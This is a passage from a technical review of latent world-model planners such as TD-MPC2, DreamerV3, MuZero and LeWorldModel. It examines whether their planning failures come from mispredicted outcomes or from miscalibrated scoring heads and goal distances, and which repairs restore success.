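In *Do-JEPA*, Resani and Shi (2026) found that a change in training could improve a model's predictions of an action's effects while worsening its ordinary predictions. They saved a simulator's state and ran it twice from there, once with an action and once with a reference action. They trained two models on the same pairs of rollouts, but only one had an extra loss that penalised errors in the predicted difference between the two outcomes. In a task where a robot finger pushes a block, this loss cut the error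 in predicted effects by about 20 per cent when the test changed the block's mass and friction, but it raised the ordinary prediction error by more than 50 per cent. The trade-off isn't inevitable, since this increase disappeared when they added the loss only at the end of training.

Predicting effects more accurately didn't necessarily lead to better plans either. A LeWorldModel planner for PushT, modified with this kind of training, had a success rate within 3 percentage points of the original's. Whether an improvement changes the choice of plan depends on how close the plans were to begin with.

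### Models that stopped at an early gate

The gated test was inconclusive for TD-MPC2. Vakalis tested three independently trained runs at two stages of training, with two kinds of starting state and two sizes of action, for 24 combinations in all. When the starting states came from a trained policy, the readout recovered the current speed in all three runs but could not resolve the effects of actions, even on real outcomes. It could not recover the current speed when the starting states came from random behaviour. On a separate dataset, the readout had reconstructed the runner's full 17-number state well.

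The early stop doesn't show whether TD-MPC2 predicts effects well or badly, because this readout can't distinguish the two. The problem also affects LeWorldModel. In a further comparison that put several models in identical situations, it failed the effect gate when the starting states came from a trained policy. Its checkpoints had passed that gate on the original Cheetah test, but only narrowly, with effect scores of 0.13 to 0.20.

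DreamerV3 raised a different difficulty, because its latent state combines a recurrent network's running summary of the past with a code sampled from the encoder's probabilities. Vakalis looked for the current state of the runner in six forms of this latent, at four training checkpoints:

| Form of the latent | Checkpoints passed, out of 4 |
|---|---|
| Logits (unnormalised log-probabilities of the codes) | 4 |
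| Probabilities of the codes | 2 |
| One sampled code | 0 |
| Most probable code | 0 |
| Recurrent summary | 0 |
| Recurrent summary and sampled code together | 0 |

Drawing up to 1,024 samples did not make up for the missing logits. This may be because logits distinguish a code with probability one in ten thousand from one with probability one in a million, while 1,024 samples will usually contain neither.

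The readout needs the full distribution, which the rest of the model does not receive. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the reward head in this type of model reads the recurrent summary and the sampled code. The readout failed on that combination at every checkpoint. Dreamer's reward head may still be able to use it, because the head is a neural network and the readout is linear. Berger and colleagues found such heads accurate on latents updated with observations, though too optimistic on imagined ones. A failure at the capture gate can therefore come from the readout rather than the planner.

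Vakalis did not test DreamerV3's rollouts, but a researcher might do so by adapting a method from *Understanding the limits of latent world models*. That study rolled DreamerV3 forward 500 times from the same start, averaged the code probabilities at each step, and compared the averages with encoded latents. The researcher could apply a readout to the averages instead.

These obstacles limit how far the results generalise. Vakalis surveyed 32 systems from 13 model families, and only the five PreJEPA models met all the original criteria for the main test. The evidence covers two tasks, one quantity in each, and five-step rollouts.

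### Disagreement as a warning sign

An engineer without a resettable simulator can't run the effect gate, and might rely on disagreement among separately trained predictors instead. Vakalis measured how well disagreement among the five PreJEPA models ranked their prediction errors. The rank correlation was 0.678 when a trained policy supplied the actions, but only 0.027 with random actions, where disagreement barely indicated which predictions had larger errors.

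Adding a measure of distance from the training data improved the ranking slightly within PreJEPA. When Vakalis applied the same combined score, unadjusted, to new models, the rank correlation fell from 0.776 to 0.756 on TD-MPC2 and from 0.417 to 0.388 on LeWorldModel. The losses are small, but they show that a correction that works for one kind of model may not carry over to another. Disagreement seems most useful for plans that resemble the training data.

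### The readout and the planner's scoring head

Vakalis's gates test what the latents represent separately from what the transition model predicts. They don't test misclassification, because the readout is a new head that Vakalis fitted to the true torso speed, and the planner doesn't use it to choose a plan. The planner uses its own scoring head, which may respond to other features of the same latent.

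A wrong reading from a rollout may not harm the planner. TD-MPC2's reward head can learn to compensate for a consistent prediction error, but a readout fitted on encoded latents would still show that error. The plan could also fail when the readout finds the right speed in both latents but the scoring head does not use it. None of the three gates can detect this cause of failure.

LeWorldModel has no reward or value head. Its planner scores plans by their latent distance to a goal, so every latent direction contributes to the score and speed accounts for only a small part of it. Vakalis did not run a planner in the gated test and makes no claim about how often one would fail.

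Other studies confirm that readout accuracy is a poor predictor of planning success. In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026), linear readouts of the PushT state from four variants of LeWorldModel had R-squared values of 0.89 or 0.90, but the variants' planning success ranged from 49 to 93 per cent. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) reports two encoders whose latents could be used to identify the chosen action about equally well, although one led to less successful plans.

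A stricter test would edit the latent and measure the effect. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) distinguishes information that a researcher can decode from information that changes the rollout when edited. The same idea would work for scoring. If moving a latent along the speed direction changes the speed readout but not the scoring head's output, the head isn't using that direction.

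### Testing the planner's own score

Much of the missing comparison now exists for planners that score plans by distance to a goal. *PhyLatent* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) took failed attempts by LeWorldModel to move a cube, restored the simulator to the moment of the decision, and executed another plan that the search had considered. It compared the planner's score (lower is better) on predicted latents with its score on encodings of the real outcomes.

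In one decision, the original plan left the cube 10 centimetres from the goal, and the alternative brought it within 1.5 centimetres. But the planner's scores for the encoded real outcomes, where lower is better, were 207 for the failed plan and 345 for the successful one. The planner would have ranked the failed plan higher even with perfect prediction, so this was a classification error.

In another decision, the error was a misprediction. The costs of the real outcomes were in the right order, at 227 for the failed plan and 81 for the successful alternative. The transition model's errors lowered the failed plan's cost by 224, to 3, and the alternative's by only 26, to 55, which reversed the order.

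Zeng and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate the two failures, so the cases don't show how common each failure is. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* made the same comparison over 300 plans from each of 64 starts. Its results pointed to prediction as the problem on PushT and, even more clearly, on Reacher. There, using the real outcomes raised LeWorldModel's rank correlation between score and physical result from 0.464 to 0.975, so prediction accounted for nearly all the error in ranking. On Cube, the goal distance was the problem in all five types of model tested.

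That study also took its 300 candidate plans and compared the 30 with the best predicted scores to the 30 whose real outcomes scored best. For LeWorldModel, the two sets shared between 2.6 and 4.1 plans on average, depending on the task, and chance alone would give 3. The candidates came from the last round of a search, which had already discarded most of the obviously bad plans.

Comparable evidence is missing for planners with trained reward and value heads. In *Operator-on-F complements value-equivalence*, Vakalis ran TD-MPC2's own value head on both predicted and encoded latents, which measures the prediction term for the score the planner actually uses. But measuring the classification term also requires the true value of each outcome.

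A full experiment could use TD-MPC2 on Cheetah. Researchers would save the simulator's state at a decision, execute several hundred candidate plans from that state, including rejected ones, and encode every real outcome. They would then run TD-MPC2's reward head on the predicted and encoded latents and compare both outputs with the simulator's reward. The candidates should stay the same because a new search adds its own failures. When *IMWM* (2026) replaced a latent planner's transition model with the true dynamics and searched again, success barely improved on the two tasks tested, and the remaining failures came from the search.

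Vakalis's readout could still help explain a classification error in this experiment. If the reward head misclassifies a real outcome whose speed the readout recovers correctly, the speed was in the latent and the head failed to use it. If the readout can't recover the speed, the encoder may have left it out, though this should first be checked with a stronger readout.

The reward head is easy to test because the simulator returns the true reward at every step. To test the value head, researchers would have to continue from each outcome with the planner's own policy and average the rewards it collects, repeating the continuation many times if chance affects the results. With 300 plans per decision and 20 continuations per plan, this would take 6,000 extra runs per decision.

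## Experiments that compare imagined rewards with executed ones

Executing hundreds of candidate plans and scoring every outcome takes a lot of resources. A simpler experiment is to run the same actions in the model and the environment, then compare the predicted rewards with the actual ones. The difference is the total error in the score. Researchers have made this comparison for MuZero and Dreamer-type models. Others have replaced one part of a planner to see whether the planner's failures disappear.

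### Value prediction error in MuZero

He and colleagues trained 30 MuZero agents on CartPole, 30 on Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft has to land by firing its engines, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. All three environments were deterministic, so the same actions from the same state always earned the same rewards. For a sequence of h actions from a real state, the team defined the value prediction error as

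error = |(r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(h−1) r_(h−1)) − (u₀ + γu₁ + … + γ^(h−1) u_(h−1))|

Here the r's are the environment's rewards, the u's are the rewards that MuZero's model predicts for the same actions, and γ is the discount. This measure does not use the value head. In CartPole, the agent earns one point for each step that the pole stays up. If the pole falls after three steps but the model predicts five points, the error without discounting is 2.

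To evaluate a policy, the team averaged the difference over the action sequences the policy would choose, then took the absolute value. Errors in opposite directions therefore cancel. If a model overestimates one sequence by 2 and underestimates an equally likely one by 2, its error for the policy as a whole is zero.

The first test used MuZero's own search, the policy that had collected the training data. Errors were close to zero at short horizons and grew with the horizon in all three environments. The longest horizons matched the training rollouts, at 10 steps in CartPole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout, so the errors grew even within the range the model was trained on. MuZero's model was therefore not value equivalent even for its own policy.

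Next, the team tried every sequence of eight actions in CartPole and of four in the other two environments. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the error tended to be. This pattern seemed clearer with more training, possibly because the agent's choices became more predictable and its data less varied.

Many rare action sequences are bad choices, and a planner can misjudge some of them without much harm. The team therefore also tested models on policies that the same agent had followed at other points in its training. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage of training. In CartPole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors on later policies, including ones that performed better. If a model does not predict that a better policy will earn more, searching more deeply with that model won't help the agent find the policy. The effect was weaker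 in Breakout, perhaps because different policies earn similar rewards over only five steps.

### How much of the error comes from prediction

These results measure the total error but don't separate prediction errors from classification errors, because MuZero's transition network outputs the reward together with the next latent state. If the network predicts a point after the pole has fallen, the latent state may represent a standing pole, or it may represent a fallen pole from which the network computed the wrong reward.

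The network computes the first reward of each rollout from an encoded latent, before it has predicted anything. In the short-horizon results, errors in this first reward were close to zero, so the reward output seems to work well on encodings of the states the agent normally visits. A few steps later the agent is usually still in such states, but the network computes rewards from predicted latents, and the error is larger. Most of the growth in error for the agent's own policy is therefore probably due to the prediction-error term of the two-term identity.

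This reasoning does not extend to rare action sequences, because they lead to states the agent seldom visits, where the reward output might be wrong even on an encoded latent. Researchers could check by executing a rare sequence, encoding each real state along the way, and using the network to predict only the next reward from each one. Any remaining error would be classification error, and the rest of the original error would come from using predicted latents.

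### Search without the learned policy's guidance

He and colleagues then tested how these errors affected planning. They ran MuZero's tree search once with its learned policy as a guide and once with every action given equal weight. In both versions, they replaced the value head's estimates with the rewards from random continuations inside the model, so that errors in the value head could not affect the result. They repeated the searches with the true environment as the model.

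Unguided search in the learned model worked somewhat in CartPole, although much less well than in the true environment, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. When the learned policy guided the search in the learned model, the search did better than the policy alone in CartPole and Lunar Lander, but the improvement was small compared with the gain from guided search in the true environment. Guided search in the learned model did not beat the policy in Breakout.

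A good guide helps any search by directing it to promising actions. With the true environment, this advantage shrank quickly as the number of simulations increased, but with the learned model it did not. He and colleagues suspected that the guide also kept the search in areas where the model was accurate. When they tested this in CartPole after 2,000 training steps, value prediction errors were lower on the paths explored by guided search than on those explored by unguided search.

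That would explain how MuZero can play well with a model that is wrong about most action sequences. It also means a test set drawn from the agent's own games can make the model look more reliable than it would be in a freer search, because such a search favours plans the model overrates. The tests still don't separate prediction errors from classification errors, because either a wrong latent or a wrong reward for a correct latent can mislead an unguided search.

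### Dreamer rollouts with and without observations

Dreamer-type models have a separate reward head, so researchers can keep the head fixed and change the latents it receives. Berger and colleagues did this on four simulated control tasks (Cartpole Swingup, Cheetah Run, Hopper Hop and Walker Run), with five training runs per task. They tested one version of the model with continuous latent codes, as in the original Dreamer, and one with discrete codes, as in later versions of Dreamer.

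In each run, the team produced two kinds of 50-step rollout from each of 1,000 starting states. In the first kind, the model updated its latent with a real observation at every step and then predicted one step ahead. The reward head scored that prediction, so even here it never scored a latent taken directly from the encoder. In the second kind, the model received no observations after the start and based each prediction on the previous one. The team executed the actions from both kinds in the simulator and, at each step, subtracted the real reward from the predicted one.

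The reward head was accurate when observations kept the latents up to date, but it consistently predicted too much reward in purely imagined rollouts, even from randomly chosen starting states. These rollouts were about three times as long as the 16 steps Dreamer imagines in training, so the errors at the end are larger than any Dreamer's actor would normally learn from.

### Drift towards familiar latents

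Berger and colleagues attribute the optimism to imagined rollouts drifting towards regions of latent space that the training data cover well. A trained agent's data consist largely of successful behaviour, so these regions tend to have high rewards. Suppose a simulated runner stumbles in a way that is rare in the training data. The runner falls in the simulator, but the imagined latent states move towards those of steady running, and the reward head predicts the reward for steady running.

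Disagreement among predictors can miss this kind of error. The team trained five networks to predict the next latent from the current one and measured how much their predictions differed. They then compared rollouts from the ten most familiar and the ten least familiar starting states in each run. From unfamiliar states, disagreement started high but soon fell to the level seen from familiar ones, while the distance between the imagined and real body positions kept growing.

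The five networks can agree even when the rollout is wrong because they all start from the same latent. Once that latent represents steady running, each network has been trained on plenty of similar data, so their predictions match. Nothing in their input shows that the real runner is on the floor. Their disagreement measures uncertainty about the next step, so it doesn't reveal errors the rollout has already made.

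The drift may not occur in every kind of latent model. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested three predictors built on DINO-WM and found that disagreement kept rising over 50 imagined steps. Its rank correlation with physical error, however, fell from 0.56 at step 1 to 0.22 by step 15. When they made the floor slippery, physical error one step ahead nearly tripled, but disagreement fell by about a quarter.

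### Whether the contrast assigns the blame

Berger and colleagues' result seems to show that the errors come from prediction, since the head was the same in both kinds of rollout and was accurate until the observations stopped. This holds if the imagined latents resemble the encodings of real, successful states. In that case, the head correctly gives a high score to a latent that represents steady running, and the error is in predicting steady running for a runner that fell.

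There is some evidence that the imagined latents represented recognisable states. The models had one decoder for images and another for body positions. The team reports that the two largely agreed on what an imagined rollout contained, even as both became less accurate. This agreement would be less likely if the latents were meaningless, though the decoders were trained together and might share some mistakes.

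A stronger check is possible because the simulator computes its reward from the runner's physical state. Researchers could decode an imagined state, place the simulated body in it, and see what reward the simulator gives. If the decoder was accurate, a high reward would confirm that the head had scored the imagined state correctly.

If an imagined latent matches no real state, engineers could blame either part, as with heads A and B.

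The two kinds of rollout also differ in their actions, because the policy chooses each action from the current latent. With regular observations, the policy responds to the body's actual position. In imagination, it responds to an imagined position, and the simulator then applies the resulting actions to a body that may be in a quite different position. The real outcomes of actions chosen in imagination are therefore likely to be worse, and may include falls that hardly occur with regular observations. The head's accuracy in rollouts with regular observations is weak evidence of how well it would score such falls.

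Separating prediction error from classification error would require a third score, the head's score for the encoding of the real outcome. Berger and colleagues did not report it. Computing it would require no further simulation, only encoding the observations from actions the team had already executed.

### Gaps in other planners

Predicted and real returns are sometimes close. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes a planner that improves its actions by following gradients through a latent model. The paper compares the two returns on Acrobot Swingup, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, and reports small differences across three training runs with ten test episodes each. It warns that its models of other tasks may be less accurate.

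In TD-MPC2, the gap between estimated and earned returns varies widely between tasks. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) compared the planner's value estimates at the start of episodes with the returns its learned policy earned. The estimates were 15 per cent too high for a one-legged hopper, 231 per cent too high for a trotting dog and 2,159 per cent too high for a running humanoid with 61 action dimensions. The planner has a real observation at the start of an episode, so its value head can make these estimates from an encoded latent. Much of the error is therefore probably misclassification, although an overestimate shared by all plans would not change which one the planner chooses.

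True values for such a comparison take a lot of computation to obtain. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) took 50 state-action pairs from a trained agent's behaviour and reset the simulator to each state. It then executed the recorded action and followed the agent's policy to the end of the episode, 100 times per pair. The resulting 5,000 runs per agent give true values that do not depend on any learned part of the planner.

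### Why some tests replace a part of the planner

Observing an agent may not be enough to explain its failures. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) proves this for the related question of how much of an agent's lost return is due to its learned model and how much would remain if its planning procedure had a perfect model. The proof constructs a family of two-step environments in which the agent's episodes look exactly the same, although the share of the loss due to the learned model ranges from none to all of it. The environments can differ only in the outcomes of actions that the agent never tries, so no amount of ordinary data distinguishes them.

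Researchers can tell misprediction from misclassification by experiment, but they have to replace the predictions and the scores one at a time. The learned model in this theorem includes its rewards, so replacing all of it with the true environment would not separate the two errors.

*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* compares predicted outcomes with real ones for five model types, including DreamerV3. When plans were scored on real outcomes instead of predicted ones, the rank correlation between DreamerV3's scores and the physical results rose from 0.137 to 0.700 on TwoRoom, from 0.270 to 0.740 on Reacher, and from 0.017 to 0.293 on PushT. This supports Berger and colleagues' suggestion that imagination is the weak point of such models. However, the study scored plans by their latent distance to a goal, not with Dreamer's reward head, and the latents for the real outcomes also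 drew on observations made along the way.

On Cube, where even real outcomes did not help, the study compared the 30 plans with the best predicted scores, the 30 whose real outcomes scored best, and the 30 that really left the block closest to its target. If q_P, q_E and q_O are the average physical errors of these three groups, then

q_P − q_O = (q_P − q_E) + (q_E − q_O)

The first bracket is the loss from using predicted outcomes, and the second is the loss that remains when the planner scores real ones. Across the five model types, the second was between 1.3 and 1.7 centimetres, while the first stayed within about 0.3 centimetres of zero. This decomposition applies the two-term identity to the quality of the chosen plans instead of their scores, and it attributes nearly all of the loss on Cube to scoring.

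### Which repair restores performance

Two studies each replaced one part of a LeWorldModel planner and reran the search. *IMWM* replaced the transition model with the simulator's true dynamics and kept the encoder, the goal distance and the size of the search. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* replaced the goal distance and kept the encoder and the transition model, on TwoRoom tasks with goals 100 steps away. It tested two trained models, one from a reproduction of LeWorldModel and one from the original release.

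| Part replaced | Task and model | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition model, with true dynamics | TwoRoom | 87.7% | 85.5% |
| Transition model, with true dynamics | Cube | 66.2% | 76.8% |
| Score, with distance between decoded positions | TwoRoom, distant goals, reproduced model | 26% | 88% |
| Score, with learned number of steps to the goal | TwoRoom, distant goals, reproduced model | 26% | 98% |
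| Score, with distance between decoded positions | TwoRoom, distant goals, released model | 14% | 70% |
| Score, with learned number of steps to the goal | TwoRoom, distant goals, released model | 14% | 34% |

The reproduced model is the clearest case so far of misclassification in a trained latent planner. Its predictions were good. Even 75 steps ahead, their error was 19 per cent of the error from assuming that nothing moves, and the planner looked only 25 steps ahead. But the latent distance to the goal stopped increasing at a real distance of about 80 units and began to decrease beyond about 120, so a planner far from the goal could improve its score by moving further away. In 26 of its 37 failures, it ended up further from the goal than it started.

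Both replacement scores for this model were trained only on encoded latents, so they could not have learned to compensate for prediction errors. Their success shows that the encoder and the transition model were already good enough. The learned score probably did slightly better than the decoded position because it accounted for the wall between the two rooms. It gave a 24 per cent higher cost to pairs of points separated by the wall than to pairs the same distance apart with no wall between them. These results come from one environment, with 50 episodes per test.

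On the released model, whose predictions were less accurate, the simpler score did better than the learned one. Retraining the learned score on both kinds of latent made it more accurate on imagined latents than the score that reached 98 per cent on the reproduced model, but it still did worse. This is probably because the retraining used actions from recorded episodes, while the search tries many others. Those actions produce unfamiliar latents, on which a neural network can give wildly wrong outputs, whereas a linear readout tends to degrade more gradually.

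*IMWM* attributes most of its remaining failures to the search, not to the goal distance. In 86 of 87 failed episodes on TwoRoom and 127 of 139 on Cube, neither of the two recorded groups of candidate plans contained a plan that reached the goal. When a group contained successful plans, the goal distance nearly always ranked one of them first.

That second finding is weaker than it sounds. Successful plans made up about 93 to 95 per cent of such groups, so even a random choice would usually have picked one. The absence of good candidates is also hard to interpret. The planner uses its scores to decide where to search next, so misleading scores can lead it away from every good plan, and the failure will look like a fault in the search. Scoring a fixed set of plans avoids this problem, but it can't show whether a repair would make the planner succeed more often when it runs its own search.

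### When one part has learned to compensate for another

The effect of replacing one part is harder to interpret if the heads have learned to compensate for prediction errors, as TD-MPC2's heads can. In *EfficientTDMPC* (2026), a related method, the heads learn to compensate for the errors of several transition models at once.

Suppose a transition model always predicts that a robot will move 2 units per second faster than it does, and the reward equals the robot's speed. A reward head trained on these predictions learns to subtract 2. If the real speed is 5, the predicted latent represents 7 and the head correctly returns 5. If a researcher replaces the predicted latent with a perfect one that represents 5, the head returns 3. Correcting the prediction makes the reward estimate worse because the prediction term of 2 and the classification term of −2 had cancelled out.

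*Understanding the limits of latent world models* removed the reward, value and policy heads from TD-MPC2 and planned with the transition model alone, to test whether the heads compensate for errors in that model. The new planner matched the original where latent predictions were accurate, but its reward dropped sharply on Pendulum and CartPole with camera images, where predictions were poor. The study concludes that the heads had been compensating for inaccurate dynamics.

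Value heads may have limited the harm from prediction errors by shortening the planning horizon, which is simpler than correcting individual latents. A value head estimates rewards far into the future, so a planner that has one needs to predict only a few steps. Without it, the planner has to predict much further ahead to swing up a pole, and prediction errors that were harmless begin to matter. In Reacher, the planner needed to look only one step ahead.

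The same study also improved prediction directly, by training new CartPole models on the true velocities along with the camera images. For TD-MPC2, the share of variation in the latents that a ten-step rollout predicted correctly rose from about 30 to 81 per cent, but its reward hardly changed. For LeWorldModel, that share was already 97 per cent, and its reward rose only from 151 to 178, far below the 757 it earned with the full physical state instead of images. Better predictions raised neither planner's reward much, probably because TD-MPC2 did not depend on ten-step predictions and LeWorldModel needed much longer ones.

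The experiment outlined for TD-MPC2 on Cheetah runs the reward head on both predicted latents and encoded outcomes, so it could detect compensation before any component is replaced. If the head is more accurate on the predicted latents, it has learned to correct the transition model's mistakes. Improving the transition model could then make the planner worse until the head is retrained too.

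## Planners in which prediction and scoring are separate parts

TD-MPC2's heads can compensate for its transition model's errors because they train on its predictions. This can't happen in some other designs. A plain distance between two latents has no weights of its own to adjust. If a success classifier is trained only on recorded videos, its training data contains none of the video model's mistakes. A Go program that applies the exact rules predicts the board without error, so its evaluation has no prediction errors to correct. In these designs, researchers can test or replace one part without changing the other.

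### Goal distances that barely register the goal

A planner such as LeWorldModel's scores plans by their squared latent distance to a goal image, which weights every direction in the latent space equally, whether or not it matters for the task. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of this in *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models*, using TwoRoom, a task where an agent has to find the door between two rooms. A linear readout recovered the agent's position from LeWorldModel's encoded latents almost perfectly (R-squared 0.998), but the directions that encode position contributed only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent of the squared distance to the goal.

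Suppose a plan's predicted latent is at a squared distance of 100 from the goal, and position accounts for 0.6 of this. A plan that takes the agent all the way to the goal reduces the squared distance by only 0.6. If the contribution from the other directions varies by 2 or 3 from plan to plan for unrelated reasons, it largely determines which plan the planner chooses.

The planner succeeded on 1.7 per cent of one set of TwoRoom tasks. It succeeded on 90.8 per cent when it kept the same model and search but measured distance only along the position directions. When it measured distance only along the remaining directions, success stayed at 1.7 per cent.

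Li and colleagues then replaced the distance with a trajectory reachability model (TRM), a small network that estimates how many time steps separate two latents. They trained it on 100,000 pairs of encoded states from recorded trajectories, each labelled with the number of steps between them, and kept the encoder and transition model frozen. The success rate on distant TwoRoom goals rose from 7.0 to 96.7 per cent. The change also worked with PLDM and on TopoNav, a navigation task with several walls.

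LeWorldModel can mispredict the effects of actions in other tasks, but its predictions here were good enough for near-perfect success once the score was right. TRM's success depended heavily on the quality of its training pairs. On the first set of tasks, it reached 97.5 per cent when the pairs covered whole trajectories, but only 36.7 per cent when the states in each pair were at most 50 steps apart. It failed completely when the labels were shuffled or when the recorded trajectories rarely passed through the door.

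TRM also guided the search towards better plans, which accounted for much of its benefit. The best plan found by a search using TRM made about 128 pixels of progress, compared with 38 for a search using the latent distance. When both scores ranked the same plans from the distance-guided search, TRM's top-ranked plan made 13 pixels less progress than the best available plan, and the latent distance's made 23 pixels less.

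*The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, which repaired TwoRoom in a similar way, also compared four trained models. They succeeded on distant goals 80, 66, 26 and 14 per cent of the time, and their rank correlations between latent and real distance fell in the same order (0.87, 0.85, 0.45 and 0.42). The paper's claim that success ran inversely to one-step prediction accuracy is only partly true, because the model that succeeded 26 per cent of the time predicted more accurately than the one at 14 per cent. The models also differed in several training settings, so the comparison doesn't show why latent distance matched real distance better in some models than in others.

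TRM's gains were smaller outside navigation. It raised success from 88.7 to 94.0 per cent on Reacher and from 6.7 to 11.0 per cent on Cube. On PushT with goals 50 steps away, a related learned score combined with the latent distance raised success from 40.0 to 52.7 per cent, a modest gain given how much better it ranked the plans. Pushing a block also depends on predicting contact accurately and finding the right actions, which a better score does not provide.

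### Repairs that retrain the model

Other researchers keep the latent distance as the score and change the latents instead. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* shows how errors in the distance and in the predictions combine. Let C be the real distance from a plan's outcome to the goal, and Ĉ the latent distance that the planner computes. Suppose the encoder multiplies real distances by a factor between μ and L, and each predicted latent lies within ε of the encoding of the real outcome. Then

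μC − ε ≤ Ĉ ≤ LC + ε

The planner is certain to rank a plan that ends at real distance C₁ from the goal ahead of a worse one that ends at C₂ if μC₂ > LC₁ + 2ε. If μ = 1, L = 3 and C₁ = 2, then even with perfect predictions (ε = 0), the ranking is guaranteed only if the worse plan ends more than 6 units from the goal. With ε = 1, the threshold rises to 8 units. With the same prediction error but an undistorted distance (L = 1), it would be only 4 units.

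This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a planner may rank plans correctly without meeting it. It also becomes harder to meet as a search narrows, because the remaining plans have more similar outcomes. With LeWorldModel on PushT, the rank correlation between latent and real costs was 0.40 for random plans but 0.04 for the final candidates.

The paper's fix, DA-LeWM, adds two small networks to LeWorldModel during training. One infers which action led from one latent to the next, and the other predicts a demonstrator's action from the current latent and the goal. Both encourage the latents to represent the effects of actions. The two networks are used only in training, and the planner scores plans by the ordinary latent distance.

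After one pass through the training data, DA-LeWM succeeded on PushT 92.7 per cent of the time, compared with 49.3 per cent for the original. After ten passes, it beat the original's published results by 1.3 to 9.0 percentage points across four tasks. The large early gain therefore mostly reflects faster learning.

Better ranking explains only part of that gain. Adding the first network alone raised the rank correlation for random plans from 0.28 to 0.42 and success from 49.3 to 64.0 per cent. Adding the second raised success to 92.7 per cent but left the correlation almost unchanged at 0.41. Retraining also changes the encoder and the transition model together, so the success rates don't show how much each error fell.

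*Predictive but Not Plannable* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two mismatches between how such models learn and how planners use them. The temporal mismatch is that training rewards accurate short predictions, while planning needs long ones. The spatial mismatch is that two latents can be close together even when the agent can't get from one state to the other in the time available. The temporal mismatch corresponds roughly to misprediction, and the spatial mismatch to misclassification.

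To address the temporal mismatch, the RC-aux method trains the model to predict several steps ahead from its own predictions. To address the spatial mismatch, it trains an additional network to predict whether one latent is reachable from another within a given number of steps. The training examples include states that the recorded agent reached only after the limit, so the network has to take the number of steps into account. The planner can also use this network to favour plans that seem to leave the goal reachable in time.

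Li and colleagues tested the two remedies separately, with the latent distance as the only score during planning:

| Training | Success on TwoRoom | Success on Wall |
|---|---|---|
| Original training, continued | 84.8% | 52.8% |
| Longer predictions only | 86.4% | 69.6% |
| Reachability only | 92.4% | 60.0% |
| Both | 93.2% | 74.8% |

Both tasks involve finding a door in a wall, but reachability training accounted for most of the improvement on TwoRoom, while training on longer predictions accounted for most of it on Wall. On Wall, training on longer predictions alone added 16.8 points and reachability training alone added 7.2. Their sum, 24.0, is close to the 22.0 points gained with both, so the two worked almost independently. But training on longer predictions also trains the encoder, so part of its benefit may have come from better distances.

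The main results of the three repairs are below. The RC-aux rows include its reachability-aware planning.

| Repair | What changed | Task | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRM | Score | TwoRoom, LeWorldModel | 7.0% | 96.7% |
| TRM | Score | TwoRoom, PLDM | 32.7% | 84.0% |
| TRM | Score | TopoNav | 15.0% | 87.5% |
| DA-LeWM, one pass | Encoder and transition model | PushT | 49.3% | 92.7% |
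| DA-LeWM, one pass | Encoder and transition model | Cube | 62.7% | 73.3% |
| RC-aux | Encoder, transition model and score | Wall | 52.8% | 83.6% |
| RC-aux | Encoder, transition model and score | TwoRoom | 88.8% | 98.0% |
| RC-aux | Encoder, transition model and score | PushT | 91.2% | 90.8% |

TRM started from a much lower success rate on TwoRoom than RC-aux did, probably because TRM's evaluation used more distant goals. Only the TRM rows isolate the effect of the score.

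### Plans that the robot never finishes

A planner can fail even when it predicts and scores a plan's outcome correctly. Many planners optimise a plan of H steps but execute only the first K before planning again. Vesessook and Yang point out in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* (ICML workshop paper, 2026) that these planners usually score the state at step H, which the agent may never reach under that plan.

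Suppose a robot can reach its goal in two steps, and the planner looks five steps ahead. Waiting for three steps and then moving gives the same final state as moving at once. If the planner chooses the plan that starts with waiting and replans after each step, it may make the same choice every time and keep the robot waiting indefinitely. The robot then never carries out a full plan, even though the prediction and the score are both right for each one.

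Vesessook and Yang fixed failures on PushT and TwoRoom by scoring the state at the end of the part of the plan the agent would execute. Adding up costs along the way fixed failures on a wider set of standard tasks. Neither change required a better model, although the poor performance under the usual score could easily have been blamed on the model.

On a harder version of TwoRoom with a distant door, the best single latent score still reached only 26.5 per cent, while planning through intermediate waypoints reached between 78.8 and 92.7 per cent. An agent may first have to move away from the goal to get through a distant door, and a score that rewards immediate closeness discourages this.

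### When the distance works but the predictions do not

The opposite fault also occurs. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) studied two released goal-distance planners, JEPA-WM and DINO-WM. They executed the 64 plans from the last round of a small search in a simulator and measured how far the top-ranked plan fell short of the best. They divided this by the average shortfall of a random choice, so 0 means always choosing the best plan and 1 means doing no better than chance. They then ranked the plans again, applying the same distance to encodings of the real outcomes instead of the predicted ones.

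For JEPA-WM, using real outcomes cut the shortfall from 0.61 to 0.06 on PointMaze, where a ball has to reach a spot in a maze, so prediction error had caused nearly all of it. On PushT, the shortfall fell only from 0.58 to 0.53, so choosing by the distance would have worked poorly even with perfect predictions. Wall was in between, with a drop from 0.38 to 0.25. DINO-WM showed a similar pattern.

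These results describe particular sets of plans, not the tasks in general. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* found that using real outcomes greatly improved one model's ranking of PushT plans. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the same two models as Zhang and Li but traced most PushT failures to the search. For each failed attempt, they used the planner's score to rate a known successful plan. In 29 of DINO-WM's 34 failures and 23 of JEPA-WM's 28, this plan received a better score than any plan the search had tried.

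The two findings are compatible. A known solution ends at the goal, so even a distorted distance can rank it ahead of plans that end far away. But the final candidates of a search often end at similar distances from the goal, so a small distortion can put them in the wrong order.

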